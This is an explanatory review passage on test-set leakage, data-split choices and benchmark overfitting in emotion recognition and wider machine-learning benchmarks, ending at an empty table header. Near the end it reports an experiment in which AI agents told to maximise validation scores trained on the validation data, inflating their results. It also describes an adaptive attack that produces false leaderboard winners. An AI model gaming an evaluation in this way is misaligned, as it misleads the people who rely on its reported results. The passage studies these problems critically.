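Teams have also used test data to choose when to stop training. In 2022, Varanka and colleagues measured the effect on NMER, the micro-expression program whose competition code kept whichever version did best on the test clips. They scored it with F1, which, for an emotion such as surprise, combines the share of the program's "surprise" answers that are correct with the share of real surprise clips it finds. The final score is the average over the emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

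NMER scored 77.2 when training stopped based on results from the test clips, and 49.6 when it ran for a fixed number of passes, the same for everyone. Varanka and colleagues also tried early stopping properly, with separate validation data, and got 49.6 again. Early stopping itself didn't improve the score, so the entire gain of 27.6 points came from using the test clips to decide when to stop.

The gain was so large partly because the competition tested on one person at a time. Its 442 clips came from 68 people, so a typical test set held six or seven clips. The code picked a separate stopping point for each person, tailored to those few clips. Varanka and colleagues suspect that the habit came from image recognition, where datasets are so large that researchers use one fixed split and check the score after every training pass.

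Two other programs from the competition gained less when Varanka and colleagues added the same shortcut. STSTNet's score rose from 71.2 to 77.4 and Off-ApexNet's from 70.3 to 83.8.

The gain from picking the best version of a model on the test data can be partly real, as later work on EEG shows. In *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Suo, Wang and Li (2026) saved a network after each of 80 training passes. They chose the best version on one group of trials and scored it on another, then swapped the groups and averaged the results. They did this first with five versions to choose from, then with all 80.

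When the training and test trials came from the same SEED recording session, the wider choice raised the score by 6.2 points on the trials used for choosing. The gain did not carry over to the other trials, where the score changed by −1.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. When the training and test trials came from different sessions, the score rose by 8.1 points on the trials used for choosing and by 4.5 on the others, so more than half of the gain carried over, at least to other trials from the same person and session. Gains also clearly carried over on two related datasets, SEED-IV and SEED-V, but with a simpler network they did so reliably only on SEED.

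This doesn't excuse the practice, because to get the 4.5 points, Suo and colleagues had to use correct answers from the session they were testing on, which a working system wouldn't have. When they chose the version on a separate validation session instead, going from five versions to 80 brought no clear improvement. Their results also mean that nobody can correct an old paper's scores by subtracting a standard amount for test-set stopping.

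### How one leaking score sets the bar

NMER scores 77.2 with the shortcut, which is higher than STSTNet and Off-ApexNet score without it. A reader who compared those figures would conclude that NMER is the best of the three programs, but when none of them uses the shortcut, NMER trails the other two by more than 20 points.

If another team builds a program that scores 73 in a fair test, it would be better than all three but look four points worse than NMER. Reviewers may ask why they should accept a method that scores lower than an existing one. The team can give up, leave NMER out of its comparison, or keep looking for changes that raise the score. One such change, test-set stopping, is easy to find in published code. Varanka and colleagues warn that results inflated by leakage discourage research in this way. They also warn that such results spread, because other researchers want to follow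 the methods with the best numbers.

Varanka and colleagues found 22 articles that compare their own results with NMER's. They also found eight articles whose public code probably has a leak. These are NMER's own article and seven of the 22. The leak may have spread through copied code, or the teams may have picked up the same habit separately. Varanka and colleagues don't report how many micro-expression papers they checked, so their count of eight doesn't give a rate.

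NMER's weakness became clear under a different test. Varanka and colleagues trained a range of programs to identify which facial muscles had moved, using five micro-expression datasets for training and a sixth for testing, and rotating through all six. NMER, this time trained without using test data to decide when to stop, averaged 14.5 on their F1 measure. A dummy program that marked every muscle as moving in every clip scored 17.8, and the best program scored 40.5.

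Comparison tables in papers on DEAP suggest similar pressure. Khan and colleagues selected 31 papers with comparable tasks, 21 of which included a table of earlier results. Only 4 of these tables listed an earlier result better than the paper's own, while the other 17 put the new method at the top. For 13 of the 21, Khan and colleagues could name at least three better models that were already published but missing from the table. They regard this as selective reporting. Some authors may have had a better reason, such as distrusting the higher figures or comparing only methods of the same type, but most readers would still have no way of knowing what was missing.

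### Recent audits, including pretrained models

Audits of other signals and newer models have found some of the same weaknesses. Rahmani, Berkvens and Weyn's *Seismocardiography for Emotion Recognition* (2025) reviewed 18 studies that used DEAP's pulse or breathing recordings, which a wearable device can collect. Six relied on a single fixed split, and five of those had no validation set. Those five teams therefore had no separate data for choosing between versions, though this doesn't prove that any of them tuned on the test data. Two other studies didn't describe their split, two used only 18 or 20 of the 32 participants without a clear explanation, and 13 reported no significance test. Rahmani and colleagues did, however, get similar results when they rebuilt the original DEAP analysis of these bodily signals.

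Reproduction attempts give less direct evidence. *LibEMER* lists 13 comparisons between published accuracies and its own reruns of the same methods, which combine EEG with other signals. Nine reruns scored lower, by 1.7 to 9.8 points, and four scored higher. The list leaves out any method whose rerun differed from the original by more than 10%, so it can't show the largest failures. *LibEER* (2024), a similar library for EEG alone, also accepted gaps of up to 10%. Leakage in the original studies could cause such gaps, but so could missing details about the method, and neither library determines which cause was responsible.

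The clearest recent evidence concerns pretrained models. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published systems (CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST). Each has an encoder, a network first trained to condense EEG into a short list of numbers, and a classifier then trained to predict emotions from those numbers. The released code for all three selects the training pass that scores best on the test participants, the same fault Varanka and colleagues found in NMER.

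Xu and Plataniotis measured how much picking the training pass with the best test score inflates accuracy. They scrambled the emotion labels in the training data from FACED, a dataset of 123 people watching 28 film clips, and trained systems to tell positive from negative clips. Balanced accuracy should have been 50%, but it was between 55% and 62%. It was higher when the test set was smaller, as one would expect from picking the luckiest pass.

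They also found a problem that a person-independent split doesn't prevent. In FACED and SEED, the film clip determines the label, and the test people watch the same clips as the training people. A system that can tell from the EEG which clip is playing can therefore predict the emotion paired with that clip in training. Xu and Plataniotis retrained the classifiers without some of the clips and compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar ones, always testing on new people. After they subtracted the scrambled-label results, accuracy was between 2 and 44 points lower on unfamiliar clips. On SEED, the drop was about 12 points for both systems tested. They left out MSHCL, which reached only 48.2% in their tests against a published 89.3%. The encoders had already processed every clip during pretraining, so their full dependence on familiar clips may be greater.

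A separate analysis of FACED, *Stimulus identity rather than emotion drives EEG classification on the FACED dataset*, reached the same conclusion using participants' reports of what they felt. Accuracy was about the same whether or not a person reported feeling the emotion assigned to the clip, and it fell when each person's own report replaced the assigned label. When the analysis kept only one clip per emotion, so that a program only had to recognise the clip, accuracy rose even though two-thirds of the data had been discarded.

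## How much do the choice of split, labels and subset change a result?

Two teams can test the same model on the same dataset, keep their test data out of training, and still report scores several points apart because they divided or trimmed the data differently. This is easy to see in speech emotion recognition, where many teams use the IEMOCAP dataset. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) sampled 88 papers in the field and found that 41% used IEMOCAP, more than twice the share of the next dataset. IEMOCAP has no official test set, so each team has to make its own.

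### How many scores one model can have

Antoniou and colleagues compared how recent papers tested their models on IEMOCAP. The papers differed in at least four ways.

| Choice | Options in published work | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Random, with speakers in both parts; one session out at a time; one speaker out at a time; session 5 only | 4 |
| Speech | All; improvised only; scripted only | 3 |
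| "Excited" turns | Merge them with "happy"; use them and drop the "happy" turns | 2 |
| Measure | Weighted accuracy; unweighted accuracy | 2 |

Weighted accuracy is the share of all turns that the model gets right. Unweighted accuracy, also called balanced accuracy, is the share it gets right within each emotion, averaged over the four emotions.

Multiplying the options gives 48 ways to score one model. Excluding the random split, which isn't person-independent, leaves 36 that a team could defend. The team also has to choose how to handle turns on which raters disagree. Chou (2024) reports in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* that keeping only turns where more than half the votes agree discards 31% of IEMOCAP, while keeping those where one emotion gets more votes than any other discards 25%. Choosing between these two rules doubles the number of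 possible scores to 72. Both rules also make the test easier, because they remove turns that people found ambiguous.

Many of the 72 scores would be close together. But a team that looks at several before choosing which to publish has the forking-paths problem described earlier, even if it calculated every score correctly.

### Speakers in both the training and test data

Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021) measured the effect of the split in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition*. They trained 14 versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two speech networks pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. They tested each version on random splits and then by leaving out one speaker at a time. The best version scored 79.58% on random splits, where the training and test data shared speakers, and 73.01% when the test speaker was left out of training.

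All 14 versions scored 4.8 to 9.4 points lower on new speakers. The top four kept the same order, so overlap did not change which model looked best. It affected the lower rankings more, with one version rising from eleventh place to seventh.

The loss can be much larger on other datasets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retrained seven models from five published papers on three acted-speech datasets (RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE). When they tested the models on speakers who were not in the training data, accuracy fell in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The largest drop was from 88% to 25% on SAVEE, where random guessing would give about 14%.

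Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Some of the original teams made altered copies of the recordings, for instance by shifting the pitch, before splitting the data at random, so copies of one recording could end up on both sides of the split. SAVEE also has only four speakers, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves two for training. The wav2vec 2.0 model, which used no altered copies, lost 6.9 points on EMO-DB, 14.0 on RAVDESS and 25.7 on SAVEE.

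*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), a study of depression in speech, has a cleaner design. It compares two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first contains no speech from the test speakers, while the second replaces 714 of its segments with speech from them. Both models are evaluated on the same test set of 714 segments, so neither the amount of training data nor the difficulty of the test can explain a difference in their results.

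### Different speech, different emotions

*Speech Emotion Recognition with Global-Aware Fusion on Multi-Scale Feature Representation* (Zhu and Li, 2022) presents a network called GLAM and tests it on each part of IEMOCAP. GLAM's weighted accuracy was 81.2% on improvised speech, 71.4% on scripted speech and 73.7% on both together. In all three tests, the training and test sets shared speakers.

When both used all the speech and random splits, GLAM scored 73.7%, about six points below the 79.6% from Wang and colleagues. But GLAM looks eight points better if its 81.2% is compared with Wang and colleagues' 73.0%, a result obtained under a different protocol. Comparison tables that leave out the protocol can therefore mislead readers even if they include every strong competitor, which many tables in DEAP papers do not.

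GLAM also shows how much a result can depend on one sentence in a methods section. Zhu and Li write that they labelled "excited" turns as "happy", which suggests they merged the two classes. Antoniou and colleagues report that the protocol dropped the original "happy" turns. When they followed it, they nearly reproduced the published 73.7%. Under their own recommended protocol, which merges the classes and tests on one speaker at a time, GLAM scored 63.82%.

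They treat this fall of almost ten points as evidence that leaving out the "happy" turns had inflated the model's score. But the new protocol also split the data by speaker. If that lowered GLAM's score as much as it lowered the scores of the 14 versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the split would account for between half and nearly all of the fall.

Antoniou and colleagues tried to reproduce nine systems, including GLAM. The table lists, by author, the six whose code ran. Feng's team developed one of the other three, and Xu's team developed two.

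| System | Published weighted accuracy | Published test | Rerun, recommended protocol | Counted as reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai | 78.15% | One speaker out | 78.15% | Yes |
| Aftab | 70.23% | One speaker out | 71.43% | Yes |
| Zou | 71.64% | One speaker out | 69.2% | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 73.01% (HuBERT), 70.99% (wav2vec 2.0) | One speaker out | 69.61% | Yes |
| Shor and Venugopalan | 73.2% | Session 5 only | 68.05% | Yes |
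| Zhu and Li | 73.70% | Random splits | 63.82% | No |

Results described here as reproducible can still differ considerably. Shor and Venugopalan's system scored five points lower across all ten speakers than on the two in session 5 alone.

*EMO-SUPERB* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites these results for a much stronger claim, that 80.77% of papers on speech emotion recognition cannot be reproduced. Antoniou and colleagues do not give this figure. It equals 21 out of 26, and their two tables of published results have 26 rows, so Wu and colleagues probably counted every row except the five successes as a failure. Many of those rows are systems that nobody tried to rerun.

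### Repeated scripts and sentences

Splitting IEMOCAP by speaker can still put nearly the same dialogue in both the training and test sets, because actors in different sessions performed the same scripts.

*Fusion Approaches for Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Acoustic and Text-Based Features* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of making five folds: at random, by speaker, and by speaker and script. Random folds raised the score of a model that used only sound, but the other two methods gave similar results. For a model that used transcripts, splitting by speaker still clearly inflated the score. Splitting by both speaker and script leaves less training data, but this hardly hurt the sound model, so it probably doesn't explain why the text model's score dropped.

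The choice of folds also changed the conclusions. A larger text model could look better than a smaller one only when the test set included scripts from the training set. Earlier papers had reported that text worked much better than sound on IEMOCAP. When the training and test sets shared no speakers or scripts, Pepino and colleagues found the two about equal, with unweighted accuracies of 55.2% for text and 56.0% for sound.

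Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Labels*, found a more extreme case in CLSE, a dataset for detecting mental effort from speech. Its participants read sentences from a fixed list while remembering letters, and each recording is labelled as low, medium or high load. The team identified 81 different sentences in the 1,800 recordings. They then gave each test recording the most common label for its sentence in the training data. This rule ignores the voice, but its unweighted accuracy was 57%, against 33% for guessing.

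When they split the data again so that training and testing used different sentences, the rule's score fell to 33%. A rebuilt version of the system that had won a 2014 competition on this dataset fell from 64% to 51%, and a HuBERT system fell from 74% to 52%. Both stayed well above 33%, so the recordings seem to contain some information about mental effort, but earlier systems had also learned which sentence went with which label.

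On IEMOCAP, Pešán and colleagues predicted the emotion knowing only which script or improvised scenario the actors were performing. They got 62%, compared with 67% to 71% for published systems that used the speech. This resembles the problem with familiar film clips in EEG datasets, except that some of the information here is legitimate. People express emotion through their words, so a program should use an angry sentence as evidence of anger. But learning to recognise a scenario written to make actors angry is useful only on IEMOCAP.

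A search for exact duplicates won't reveal this, because two performances of one script can differ by a few words. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) compares the full text of dialogues in training and test data. It found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog, a text dataset, were copies of training dialogues, but it found no copies in IEMOCAP.

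### Lucky runs and lucky splits

Even with every choice fixed, a score changes from run to run. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, generated from a seed that the researcher can set. Pepino and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds. The middle half of the sound model's scores spanned 1.9 points, more than the 0.8-point gap between the typical scores of the sound and text models. They report that the ranking of their systems often changed considerably with the seed.

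For emotion in written dialogue, *Context-Dependent Embedding Utterance Representations for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2023) reports that F1, averaged over the emotions, varies by about 3 points between seeds. It also notes that leading models often differ by less than 1 point.

The random choice of test data has a similar effect. Zhu and Li repeated their 80/20 split of IEMOCAP 100 times, and GLAM's accuracy on all the speech had a standard deviation of 1.25 points. Chance would produce roughly that much variation in a test set of about a thousand turns. They warn in their appendix that a team could get a high accuracy by choosing one favourable partition.

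In their comparison, an older network called MHCNN averaged 69.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.69. If its scores follow a bell curve, we would expect the best of 100 splits to reach about 74.0%, slightly above GLAM's average of 73.7%. A team that published only MHCNN's result on its best split could therefore claim to beat a model that is nearly four points better on average.

Reporting only the best result from several seeds or splits is multiple testing, which is easy to overlook when a team has tried only one model. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, David Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on an image dataset. Most gave similar scores, but it was surprisingly easy to find one that scored far above the average.

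Publishing the average and spread of all runs removes the advantage of picking the best one, but small differences remain uncertain. *Emotion as a Distribution* (Lin, Yang and Chen, 2026) averaged three seeds on IEMOCAP and got an unweighted accuracy of 73.0%. When the whole experiment was repeated, the average was 72.1%.

### Have standard splits caught on?

Two projects published in 2024 offer ready-made splits for speech datasets. Wu and colleagues cover six datasets, and *EmoBox*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, covers 32. Both keep the two speakers of an IEMOCAP session together.

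Wu and colleagues explain that recordings of one speaker often contain some of the partner's speech. Leaving out one speaker at a time, as Antoniou and colleagues recommend, can therefore put the test speaker's voice in the training data. Zou's system scored 71.64% when one speaker was left out at a time and 69.80% when whole sessions were left out. Antoniou and colleagues attribute such differences to the larger training set that remains when only one speaker is left out, but the test speaker's voice in the training data could contribute too.

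The two projects also use different labels. Ma and colleagues use the common four classes, while Wu and colleagues keep all the original emotions and allow several for one turn. The large version of WavLM, another pretrained speech network, gets an average F1 of 69.3 on IEMOCAP in the first project and 33.6 in the second. These scores can't be usefully compared, though differences in how the projects train their classifiers may also contribute to the gap.

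There is some sign that the EmoBox splits are being adopted. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that process speech, follows them. Like EmoBox, it attributes IEMOCAP's split to the dataset's makers, although they supplied the five sessions but no rule for testing on them. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) still describes IEMOCAP as lacking an established scheme.

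The clearest recent evidence is a table in which Lin and colleagues list five other systems. All five merge "excited" with "happy", so the field seems to be settling on the same labels, but the data splits still differ. One system leaves out one session at a time, another leaves out one speaker at a time, and a third uses five person-independent folds. The other two are described only as using five-fold cross-validation. All five results are from a single run, with no spread across seeds reported. Five systems are too few to estimate how common each practice is.

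A dataset can fall out of use even if it has an official split. FAU-AIBO, a dataset of German children's speech, has had one since 2009, with one school for training and another for testing. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say researchers largely abandoned the dataset, although it is larger and less staged than IEMOCAP.

### The case against a single protocol

Some of this variation is useful, because the protocols test different things. Improvised speech is closer to ordinary conversation than a memorised script. A test with all the original emotions suits a program that must handle more than four. Antoniou and colleagues accept this, and ask only that researchers report results on the common protocol first, then any others they want. Deciding which protocol to report first before seeing any scores would also prevent a team from leading with the one that happened to give the best score.

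A shared protocol has its own drawback, because every team then learns from scores on the same test. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. They used a separate validation session to decide when to stop training, but they compared all their designs on the same five test sessions. To reduce this risk, they fixed the settings before the comparisons and treated small differences in score as noise.

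Agreeing on fixed folds for IEMOCAP would probably add little risk of overfitting, because full cross-validation leaves no unused speakers however a team arranges the folds. Agreeing to test only on session 5 would leave eight speakers for developing models, but it would be riskier. If teams kept choosing designs by their session 5 scores, the field would be adapting its models to that session's two speakers.

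## Have heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks been overfitted?

When researchers use earlier scores to guide each new model, the theory allows errors of up to 53 points for a hundred models and 1,280 independent trials. Measuring how close ordinary research comes to that limit requires comparing results on a heavily reused test set with results on a fresh one. The best-known comparisons come from benchmarks outside emotion recognition. A benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed test and usually a public ranking of scores. Two studies in 2019 found much less overfitting than the theory allows. Later work has tested several explanations for this finding and identified conditions under which it may not hold.

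### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. Researchers had used both benchmarks intensively for almost ten years, and most ImageNet papers developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 pictures. The team took new pictures from the original sources, gave the labellers the original instructions, and ended up with 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

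Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on old source) + (accuracy on old source − accuracy on new source) + (accuracy on new source − new score)

"Accuracy on a source" means the accuracy a model would have over an unlimited supply of pictures from that source. The first part is adaptive overfitting, along with any luck in the old test. The second is distribution shift, meaning here that the new pictures are harder or easier than the old ones. The third is luck in the new test, which would rarely exceed one percentage point with 10,000 pictures.

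Comparing models from different years can help separate adaptive overfitting from distribution shift, which a single model's scores on the old and new tests can't do. Researchers designed later models after seeing more results on the old test, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated those models' scores the most. Later models would then lose more than earlier ones on new pictures, and much of their apparent progress would disappear. If the new pictures are simply harder, every model's score should fall and the order should stay much the same.

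The models' ranking hardly changed between the old and new tests. On CIFAR-10, the same model was best on both. On ImageNet, the best model on the old test came third on the new one, within a tenth of a point of the new leader. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why the differences between models grew. They assume that each picture has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and both follow a bell curve. Accuracies can then be converted into standard deviations, with 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. If the new test is harder by a fixed amount, every model drops by the same number of standard deviations, which is few percentage points near 100% and many near 50%. The last column below applies this conversion to the published accuracies.

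| Benchmark and model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, method from before deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, method from before deep learning | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

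Under the bell-curve model, the oldest and newest methods on CIFAR-10 lost the same amount, as they would on a uniformly harder test. The newest method's smaller drop in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that it generalizes better to new pictures, but there is also no sign that its score came from overfitting. On ImageNet, the best model lost slightly more than the old ones, a difference equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Adaptive overfitting could explain that difference, but so could the simplicity of the bell-curve model, which Recht and colleagues present only as an illustration.

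As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking argument also can't detect whether reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the order would stay the same. To rule out such inflation, they would have needed new pictures from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### How the new pictures were chosen

Recht and colleagues showed that careful researchers could easily have made the new ImageNet test much harder by accident, which makes distribution shift a plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy. They asked at least ten crowd workers per picture whether it showed the object named in its label, and called the share who agreed the selection frequency. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different rule for this share each time. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set, 3.2 points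 lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three sets were new to the models, so reuse can't explain the differences between them.

The set with the 11.8-point drop was the one meant to match the original, and its average selection frequency was slightly higher (73% against 71%). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained why the new pictures could still be harder. Ten workers give only a rough measurement. If 60% of all workers would accept a picture, there is about a one in six chance that at least eight out of ten will accept it. The pool of candidates contained many mediocre pictures, so a good number got in because their measured frequency was too high by chance. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures, so a high measured frequency there was more likely to be accurate.

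Engstrom and colleagues tested this by showing each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new pictures were harder to recognise. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in their analysis remained unexplained. Even if all of that were adaptive overfitting, it would be less than a third of the drop, and some of it may come from other differences between the two sets.

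### Kaggle's second score

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching the new data to the old. Kaggle usually divides a competition's test data at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for both, but they see only their public scores until the competition ends. Because both parts come from the same source, there is no distribution shift between them. If entrants have adapted to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public scores, even if every entrant is affected equally.

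*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one. The most popular of these had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores agreed closely even among the top tenth of submissions. In two other large competitions, the scores of the top tenth differed by about a point, but in one of them the private scores were higher.

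There were some traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test data would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. Large gaps were more common than chance predicted, especially among the top submissions. They were least common among each team's first submission, which could not have been adapted to earlier scores. Mild adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But similar submissions also tend to have similar gaps, so the calculation overstates the amount of independent evidence. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that overfitting may have happened but usually inflated scores by less than a point.

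Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the data at random. The other four had very small test sets, at least in effect. One had 90 public examples, two had 209 and 100 private examples, and the fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers and suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Their reassuring result therefore applies mainly to large test sets.

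Competition entrants can deliberately overfit to a public ranking. In a Kaggle competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public ranking by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Its results peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data. Only this team's method is known, so the case shows that overfitting can change a ranking, but not how often it does.

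### Why reuse has done so little damage

One explanation is that researchers' models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. Two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. As explained earlier, the best of many similar models gains less from luck.

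Mania and colleagues estimated how much similarity between models increases the number that can be tested reliably when the models are chosen in advance. With ImageNet's 50,000 pictures, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models before the risk of any score being off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. When models are chosen based on earlier scores, the improvement depends on the similarity among all the models a team might have built under any possible results, which nobody can observe directly.

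ImageNet's thousand classes may also limit overfitting, since Feldman and colleagues proved that overfitting takes more submissions when there are more classes. But this can't be the main reason for the Kaggle results, because forty of those competitions were scored with a measure normally used for two-class problems and also showed little overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggested a third explanation, that developers mostly ignore small differences in score and build on a result only when it clearly beats the previous best. Each score then has much less influence on what they try next. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the ranking of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, using a rule that updates the public score only after a clear improvement. The ranking hardly changed, but the entrants had worked with ordinary scores, so this did not test how they would behave under the rule.

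Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed a fourth explanation in 2021, that successful models have short descriptions. If an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set could rebuild a model from a few words, those words can't contain much information about particular test pictures. Someone could also have listed every description of that length before the test set existed, so the model is one of a limited number fixed in advance. The risk of overfitting grows slowly with the number of such models.

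### Can another agent rebuild the model from 32 tokens?

Whether reuse causes overfitting is hard to test on human researchers, because they can't forget the scores they have seen. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used AI agents, because a new copy of an agent has no memory of an earlier copy's experiments. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus eight tasks, including classifying census records and images, generating pictures, and modelling text. The agent wrote code, trained models and checked them against a validation set, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. The researchers used separate data to measure how well the models really worked.

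Whenever this agent reached a new best score, a second agent condensed its method into a recipe of at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A third agent received only the recipe and the training data. For 38 of 41 recipes, it came within 5% of the first agent's validation score or beat it. Without a recipe, it only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the recipes did carry useful information. One recipe for a language model still worked at 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at eight, which left no room for several settings.

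The 5% allowance is generous. For a model with 90% accuracy, it permits a shortfall of 4.5 points, which could hide the small gains that many papers report. The mathematical guarantee for short recipes is also loose. With 50,000 possible tokens and 50,000 validation examples, a 32-token recipe's score could still be off by about 6 points. Bertran and colleagues point out that real recipes draw on a much smaller vocabulary, but they don't have a good way to count it. The first agent's scores on the validation data and the reserved data stayed close on all eight tasks, which is more direct evidence against overfitting.

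They also tested Blum and Hardt's idea about clear improvements by telling the agent only whether each model beat the best so far, instead of giving it numerical scores. The agent still did at least as well on the reserved data in all eight tasks, so it hadn't needed exact scores to find good models. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement, so the agent could learn little about the validation set from them. On the five classification tasks, this guaranteed that the measured accuracy was within 0.6 to 2.5 points of the true accuracy, depending on the task and the stage.

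Bertran and colleagues then told agents to maximise validation performance by any means and let them see the validation examples. For several tasks they also made overfitting easier, for example by adding wrong labels. Many agents trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the reserved data. Fresh agents with 128-token recipes failed to reproduce any of those 38 scores and 6 of the other 64. Short recipes can therefore expose blatant leakage. It is unknown whether they would also expose a point or two gained slowly over years of published scores.

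### When there are several ways to be best

The idea that developers respond only to clear improvements depends on everyone agreeing which model is best, but many language-model benchmarks report scores on several tasks. Suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. The first model is best for someone who cares only about the first task, the second for someone who weighs the tasks equally, and the third for someone who cares only about the second task. Any of the three models could count as a new record, and each record reveals more about the test set.

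Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how large a test set must be to maintain a fixed accuracy as more models are submitted. With a single criterion, the test set has to grow only with log k, where k is the number of models submitted. With more criteria, the required size grows exponentially in their number until it reaches the order of √k, the worst case for reuse in general, at only about log k criteria. For 32,768 submissions, log k is about 10 and √k is about 181. The true requirements also include constants, so these figures illustrate the difference in scale and aren't numbers of test questions.

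Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They picked two models with different strengths and created thousands of combinations of them. For each combination, they chose at random which model would answer each question. After submitting all the combinations, they took a majority vote of those that had done well, much as in the boosting attack described earlier. They called the result a false winner if it ranked first on the questions used for the attack but not on questions held back.

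In one version, the attacker saw a score only when a combination set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw the scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Each version ran 250 times per benchmark.

| Benchmark | False winners, single score | False winners, several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
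| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final combination ranked first on the held-back questions in any trial. Results varied widely around the averages, with a single score giving almost complete protection on HELM Lite and very little on LiveBench. Requiring larger improvements helps, though it also excludes some genuine progress. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a combination to beat earlier ones by more than half a point reduced false winners to 8.4% with a single score and 66.8% with several criteria.

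These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. They show that a benchmark can be vulnerable even if it releases only results that look like improvements. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The reassuring studies from 2019 mostly concerned a single score, so they can't answer that question for benchmarks with many scores.

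### What if everyone tunes on the test set?

Many well-known systems were tuned on the data used to report their scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list the language models BERT and RoBERTa among the examples. One reason is that benchmark organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers use the validation set both to tune their systems and to report scores.

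To measure the effect, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five datasets. MNIST-1D is a simplified digit-recognition task, CIFAR-10 is the image benchmark described above, and the other three are two-class language tasks. They compared eight network designs on each dataset. They split the data afresh 30 times and trained every design with 30 random combinations of settings on each split. They then chose the best combination once by validation score and once by test score.

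The table shows how much the second method raised the test score and how many of the eight designs changed places in the average ranking. In the fourth column, one design at a time is tuned on the test set and the others on validation data. In the last column, all eight are tuned on the test set.

| Dataset | Task | Gain in points | Changed places if one is test-tuned | Changed places if all are |
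|---|---|---|---|---|
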